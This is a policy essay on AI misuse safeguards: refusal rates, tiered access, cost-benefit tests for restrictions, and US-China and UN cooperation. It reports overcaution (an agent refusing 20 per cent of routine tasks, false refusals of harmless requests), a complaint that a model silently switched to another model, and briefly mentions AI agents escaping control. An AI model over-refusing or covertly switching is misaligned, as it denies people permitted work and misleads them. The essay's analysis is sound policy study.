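Complaints can reveal problems that an average hides. Mike Famulare, who models diseases for the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 silently switched to another model when he used it in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, says that Fable 5 tells users when it passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of a switch in any of their 1,945 refusals, but they used the API rather than Claude Code, which may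 explain the difference. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, but it gives an auditor something specific to check.

Forrester adds that Fable 5's safeguards also cover chemistry. The biology rates are a poor guide to how the safeguards affect legitimate chemistry users, because chemists use different terms and ask about different materials. A regulator would need a separate test with ordinary chemistry questions from industry, teaching and medicine.

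### Who bears the cost?

Tiered access reduces the burden of restrictions only for people who qualify. Large institutions qualify more easily because they have lawyers, accreditation and security staff. If an application takes 40 hours of work, that is a full day per employee at a five-person firm but less than 30 seconds per employee at a company with 5,000.

Restrictions might disadvantage legitimate users such as the students in the security competition. They defend real systems against skilled attackers, but Anthropic's tier for penetration testing is open only to organisations, and OpenAI's Daybreak Red only to businesses. The students could apply as individuals for lower tiers. Independent researchers face the same limit, even if they have found serious flaws before.

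Forrester argues that access to Mythos 5 requires a large budget as well as approval, and that this has widened the gap between rich and poor organisations in cybersecurity. This is a consultant's judgement rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. OpenAI subsidises access for water systems and community banks, but they still need approval.

Restrictions may harm users in poorer countries in two ways. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian warns that rules focused narrowly on restriction can raise barriers for developing economies. He adds that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and weak infrastructure but are less able to respond. If a provider gives its best security tools only to large Western companies, attackers may turn to hospitals and banks elsewhere.

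There is little evidence of what these users gain from open access. Özcan and colleagues cite a report by the software platform GitHub that its contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America surged in number in 2024, which GitHub attributed indirectly to open AI tools. Better internet access or a growing software industry could also explain the surge. Still, the surge suggests that many potential users live in places where an approval system built around American certificates and company registers would work badly.

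Country-based restrictions also make suspicious behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic treated users' attempts to hide their location as a warning sign in its biology cases. But a harmless scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable must also hide their location to use it. Some of these restrictions may be justified, but each one gives more honest people a reason to hide where they are.

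Identity checks reduce users' privacy even when everyone passes. A provider that stores identity documents alongside records of sensitive research holds data that a thief or a hostile government would want. Those records might reveal a flaw in a government system that a security researcher plans to report, or a scientist's unpublished discovery. People who know that reviewers can read their requests may also avoid asking about legitimate subjects, and refusal rates leave out questions that are never submitted.

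A standard could reduce this exposure by having a separate body check the documents and tell the provider only that the person qualifies. That body could store the person's name under a code and release it to police who have a court order. The provider could still ban the person. However, the checking body would become an attractive target. Records of requests need a separate time limit, long enough for investigators to connect the stages of an attack.

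Approval can also give a few companies market power. If a government approves only two providers to offer advanced security tools, they can charge more and change the terms at short notice. Customers already depend on safeguards they don't control. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks and found that refusal rates on dangerous requests had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points in three of them. If a similar change affects the requests of a laboratory that has built its work around one model, the laboratory may have no approved alternative.

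Restrictions also give approved customers an advantage. A large security company with access can find flaws faster than a small competitor without it, then use that record to win the contracts that prove it is eligible for access. A regulator can weaken this cycle by publishing the eligibility criteria and requiring providers to assess every applicant who meets them. It should also avoid making safeguards so expensive that only the largest developers can comply.

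### When is a restriction proportionate?

A restriction is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the benefits it takes away. In symbols, the test for one year is:

A × s × (1 − w) × H > L + D + C

A is the number of attacks the model would make possible without the restriction, s is the share of those attacks the restriction blocks, w is the share of blocked attackers who succeed by other means, and H is the average harm of an attack. L is the value of the legitimate work lost, D is the harm from attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help, and C is the cost of running the restriction.

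Suppose a model would make 200 extortion attacks possible, each causing $1 million of harm. A restriction blocks half of them, but 60 per cent of the blocked attackers succeed with another model. The restriction therefore prevents 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $1 million = $40 million of harm. If legitimate users lose $20 million of work, weaker defence costs $15 million and administration costs $3 million, the total cost is $38 million, which is $2 million less than the harm prevented. If 70 per cent of the blocked attackers succeeded by other means, the restriction would prevent only $30 million of harm, $8 million less than it costs.

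That share is hard to estimate. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 questions that they thought models should refuse to answer for the general public, and the most permissive model gave a substantive answer to 379. An attacker refused by a strict model could therefore get an answer from a more permissive one. However, the researchers did not judge whether the answers were accurate or usable, and permissive models are often less capable. Strict safeguards matter most on models that can do something the permissive ones can't.

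The number of attacks matters even more when the attacks are biological. If an unrestricted model added a one in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. At one in a million, it would be $1 million. We cannot tell which probability is right from a few years without an attack. Anthropic's argument that misuse could be catastrophic is a good reason to expect a high H, but it is little help in estimating how many attacks the safeguards prevent.

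The benefits lost are also uncertain, because a user who is refused may still get the work done by rewording the request, choosing another model or solving the problem alone. If a blocked request really goes to Opus 4.8, the loss is the difference in performance between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On MedQA, Opus 4.8 answered 95.0 per cent of the questions correctly and Fable 5 answered 96.6 per cent, so a student would lose very little. The gap was larger on the specialist exam, where Opus 4.8 scored 52.7 per cent and Fable 5 scored 66.1 per cent. These comparisons are rough because Fable 5's scores exclude the questions it refused.

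A refusal might delay a treatment or leave a hospital's network open to attack, and nobody would trace the harm back to the refusal. A provider with more qualified applicants than places could measure the effects of refusal better by choosing among them by lottery. It could then compare how many flaws were repaired, or how long research tasks took, among those admitted and those turned away. A lottery would also be fairer than favouring the best-known applicants, and the results would provide evidence on both legitimate work and defence.

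The total also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A rule might pass the test while placing nearly all its burden on patients with rare diseases or on small laboratories. Their losses are a reason to look for a less harmful version of the rule, even if the public as a whole gains.

### Cheaper restrictions

The most useful remedy is to restrict particular tasks rather than whole subjects. Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse a small group of the most dangerous biological questions from ordinary users, answer a second group only for verified researchers, and answer everything else. Results from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that better targeting is possible. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate in the two restricted groups rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

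A narrow list of forbidden tasks needs regular revision, because experts will disagree about when a task becomes dangerous and attackers can disguise a forbidden one. Letting the model reason about the underlying biology may help, but the early evidence is weak. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge a request instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok identified 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hidden hazards, up from 13 per cent. But GPT-5.5 also refused 20 per cent of routine tasks, up from 4 per cent.

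Appeals can correct mistakes with less staff time than reviewing every flag. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 innocent people in the opening example appeal, staff review about 500 of their cases instead of all 10,000. Attackers can appeal too, so the provider should require proof of identity and not reveal exactly which words triggered the classifier. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal within a published time limit. A security team facing a live break-in cannot wait two days, so it needs advance approval or an emergency contact.

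Accredited institutions could take over much of the work of verifying users. A university or hospital already knows who works in its laboratories, and its safety committee may have reviewed their projects. It could vouch for a student without sending the student's documents to every AI provider. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified scientists need not follow the same standard as a public chatbot. An institution that approves people carelessly should lose its accreditation. Independent researchers would need another route, such as a professional society or a public body. Institutions in poorer countries should be able to qualify without an American partner.

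Providers should also publish error rates for each field, measured on both harmless and dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that shows both rates side by side. Providers would have to repeat the tests after each significant change to a model or its filters.

Current tests are too small to verify very low error rates. Marshall and colleagues used 144 harmless questions. A model that answered all of them could still have a false refusal rate of up to about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Among 10 million users, that rate would mean 200,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless requests with no refusals, and the requests would have to resemble what people in the field ask.

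Expiry dates would keep a restriction from staying in force merely because nobody reviewed it. A cyber restriction could lapse after a year unless the regulator showed that it still prevented enough harm. The review should come sooner if people can already download an equally capable model. An automatic lapse is riskier for the most dangerous biological tasks, because a useful safeguard could end by accident if a political dispute or an overworked agency delayed its renewal. For those tasks, the law should require a public review by a fixed date but leave the restriction in force until the regulator decides.

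Incident data can justify loosening a rule, but a low count may mean that the rule is working. A regulator could relax it for one group first and track misuse. If 10,000 verified researchers used a less restricted model without any misuse, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or 30 times the share of attackers in the opening example. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 users with no misuse, even if the provider detected every case. Such a trial could work for common security tasks, but biology has too few researchers and too few attacks. There, the regulator would have to rely mainly on uplift trials and open restricted tasks one at a time, starting with those that would help medicine most and attackers least.

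## Can national standards work without other countries?

A government can make its own companies refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker can look abroad for a model that answers them. How well a country's rules protect it therefore depends on the most capable unrestricted model available anywhere.

Suppose country A's best model finds 90 of the 100 software flaws in a test, country B's finds 80, and the best model from anywhere else finds 50. The table shows what happens if a criminal is willing to switch models.

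| Who restricts its model | Best model the criminal can still use | Flaws put out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | A's, which finds 90 | 0 |
| A only | B's, which finds 80 | 10 |
| B only | A's, which finds 90 | 0 |
| Both | Another country's, which finds 50 | 40 |

Country A's rules alone keep 10 flaws out of the criminal's reach, and country B's alone keep none, but together they keep 40 out of reach. Each country's rules therefore do more if the other country joins. If a third country releases a model that finds 80 flaws, A and B's combined rules keep only 10 out of reach.

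The example somewhat understates the effect of national rules, because some criminals will not bother to switch. A country with the world's leading models also gains time by restricting them, though perhaps only about half a year before open-weight models catch up.

### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In the Brookings essays that came out of it, Kyle Chan suggests three ways for the two governments to work together against non-state actors:

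- common guidelines for deployed models, including limits on what they may answer about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons;
- shared information on people who have tried to misuse models, such as their methods, sample requests and answers, likely aims and possible identities;
- emergency channels for a crisis that may involve a non-state actor.

The emergency channel is the easiest to set up. Chan imagines a group that attacks one country and makes the attack look like it came from the other. A quick call could help the two governments avoid blaming each other. Officials would need to send technical evidence with any denial, because a government that had launched the attack would deny it too.

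Sharing information about suspects has some precedent in the limited cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs that Chan cites. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that joint work against drugs and online fraud had produced good results, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Agreeing on common guidelines would be harder, since even American companies disagree about when a capability becomes dangerous.

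Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, thinks cooperation is feasible on three conditions. The governments should work on specific dangers, such as break-ins at hospitals or banks, without first trying to settle their political differences. They should build trust through small steps, such as adopting similar safeguards in parallel or discussing hypothetical crises together. The rules should not hold back poorer countries' development, so Qi prefers stronger institutions and technical safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI.

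That last condition could clash with Chan's guidelines. Guidelines about refusals would have little effect on China's many open-weight models, because users can retrain them not to refuse. Guidelines that stopped developers from publishing the weights would be more effective, but they are the kind of broad limit Qi wants to avoid.

Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, doubts that two countries are enough, because attackers would move to whichever system had the weakest rules. Zheng proposes that China and the United States first agree on a few forbidden uses, then bring in other countries, partly through the United Nations. Progress has been slow even between those two countries. Their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved nothing substantive, which Zheng attributes to different views of the threat, different policies and the change of government in Washington.

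Michael O'Hanlon supports sharing information and setting basic safety standards but is sceptical about verification. He notes that governments have struggled to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects these efforts to succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose.

Safeguards on public models are easier to check than laboratories. An American tester can open an account with a Chinese provider, or download its model, and see what the model refuses. SecureBio's comparison of 52 models shows that outsiders can do this on a large scale. But they cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own staff or for a government customer.

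### What the governments have agreed

After a summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would hold a continuing dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They differ mainly in that the American statement uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

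Neither statement mentions non-state actors, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides had discussed both AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

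The US and Chinese governments planned a further exchange for November. Bessent expected it to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. According to these people, the negotiators wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The commentary's examples are models that escape or go out of control, so a reporting channel like this might not cover a criminal who misuses a model that works as intended.

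It is not clear whether the exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was apparently not the planned exchange, because Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due five days later. At the end of the month there seemed to be no public report that it had happened.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it afterwards, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding concerns the two countries' own armed forces, so it does not directly address gangs or terrorists. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, a position that is compatible with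 a hotline but probably not with binding common rules.

An incident channel between the United States and China also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so its officials may have nothing to pass on. A hotline between governments also would not have sped up OpenAI's late report to the Australian government.

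### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States would lose from any such agreement. American courts would enforce it at home, while China's leaders would let their own companies ignore it. They add that China is behind on the best models and the chips to run them, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms treaties as precedents.

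They also think verification is nearly impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They want Washington and its allies to deny China chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled staff instead of negotiating. They cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of the article that contains these two arguments, which is a reason to check the estimates before relying on them.

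Their case is strong against a treaty that limits how capable each country's models may be, because a government that cheated could gain an advantage in war or trade, and the other side might not find out for years. Their case is much weaker against Chan's proposals. Zheng replies that the two countries would be restricting third parties rather than each other, and that both face attacks from those parties. China would gain little by breaking a promise to make its public models refuse questions about nerve agents, and American testers could find out by asking the models.

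The United States and China have a stronger shared interest in stopping some threats than others. A pandemic would spread to both countries, so each has a selfish reason to stop a terrorist from starting one. An extortion gang that attacks only American hospitals does no direct harm to China, and a government may tolerate criminals who trouble a rival. It may also be unable to share what it knows about a group of hackers without exposing its own contractors. Bessent said in November that criminals or others were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Cooperation is therefore most plausible on biological weapons and least plausible on ordinary cybercrime, which accounts for most of the recorded misuse.

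Denying chips to China could delay the next powerful Chinese open-weight model, which would help, but it would not solve the problem of non-state actors either. A gang can run an existing model on a few machines, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how people get around chip restrictions with false paperwork and rented computers. A government could keep its export controls and still exchange warnings about terrorists.

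### Resolution 1540 as a model

The UN Security Council has already made one rule about non-state actors that binds every country. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, and the resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. States must:

- give no support to non-state actors who try to get or use such weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire, possess or use them for terrorism, or to assist or finance an attempt;
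- account for and protect related materials, and control them at borders and in exports.

A Council committee collects reports on these laws and controls, and helps states that need support find others that can provide it. The ban on assistance is broad enough to cover someone who knowingly uses an AI model to help a terrorist build a chemical weapon. But the resolution does not require states to regulate AI companies, and it does not cover computer crime or radiological weapons.

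States have been better at filing reports than at building controls. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent at least one report to the Security Council's 1540 Committee. The committee records which laws a state has, but it does not grade compliance or punish failure. In 2016, twelve years after adopting Resolution 1540, the Council was still urging states to pay more attention to enforcement, finance, export controls and the security of materials. Some countries lack trained inspectors, and others have more urgent problems. A national law also cannot bind a group that controls its own territory. UN-backed investigators found that Islamic State used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015.

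Such attacks were already rare, so nobody can say how many the resolution has prevented, but it gave governments a reason to pass laws that many of them lacked.

This system is poorly suited to software. A state can list a chemical, count the drums in a warehouse and notice if one is missing. But someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can send the copy abroad without going through customs. The resolution also covers weapons that no private person has a good reason to own, whereas hospitals and banks need the same AI capabilities that criminals use against them. A list of dangerous models would go out of date within months as smaller models caught up.

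The duty on each state to act within its own borders is the part worth copying. A resolution on AI could require every state to make providers report serious attempts to build weapons, keep records for investigators and protect restricted weights from theft. It could leave the methods to national law, which would partly address Qi's concern about development. Rich countries could pay for training and equipment. But any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a new resolution, and the position Trump took in Shenzhen makes American support unlikely for now. Applying the existing resolution to AI-assisted weapons, as Pan and Cheng propose, would need less agreement because states already have the basic duty.

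### What countries could share

A common form would make reports from different countries easier to combine. The OECD published one in February 2025, in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover such things as the date, the type of harm and its severity. But the framework is voluntary, and countries that use the same form can still require reports of different events. The EU and California already differ in which events they require to be reported, so a combined total would partly measure differences in the law. China is not an OECD member, but it could adopt the same items.

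For urgent warnings, governments need less information than a full report contains. The table sets out a possible minimum.

| What to share | What the other country can do with it | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a serious attack is under way, and its likely targets | Warn the targets and avoid blaming the wrong government | How the sender detected it |
| Digital fingerprints of malicious files | Search its own networks for the same files | The files and the victims' names |
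| The type of safeguard that failed | Test its own models for a similar weakness | The requests that defeated it |
| Yearly counts of serious attempts, by type of weapon | See whether misuse is growing or moving between countries | Users' identities and conversations |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who has the same file gets the same code, but rebuilding the file from the code alone is impractical. Two rivals can therefore compare codes to find out whether the same gang has attacked both of them, without handing each other a working weapon. The method fails if the attacker changes the file even slightly, so it is most useful in the first hours of an attack.

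Chan's list also includes sample requests and possible suspects. The sample requests could help an attacker if they leaked. A government could use suspects' names to pursue dissidents or to learn whom the other government is watching, so names should go only through police channels, case by case, with evidence of a serious crime.

The two governments could start with biology, where their interests overlap most. Each could name the few tasks that its public models must refuse, test the other's models with its own secret questions, and report only the share of questions they answered. Neither would have to reveal its questions, classifiers or weights. They would still need a way to handle models that anyone can download and retrain, which neither government has publicly offered to restrict.
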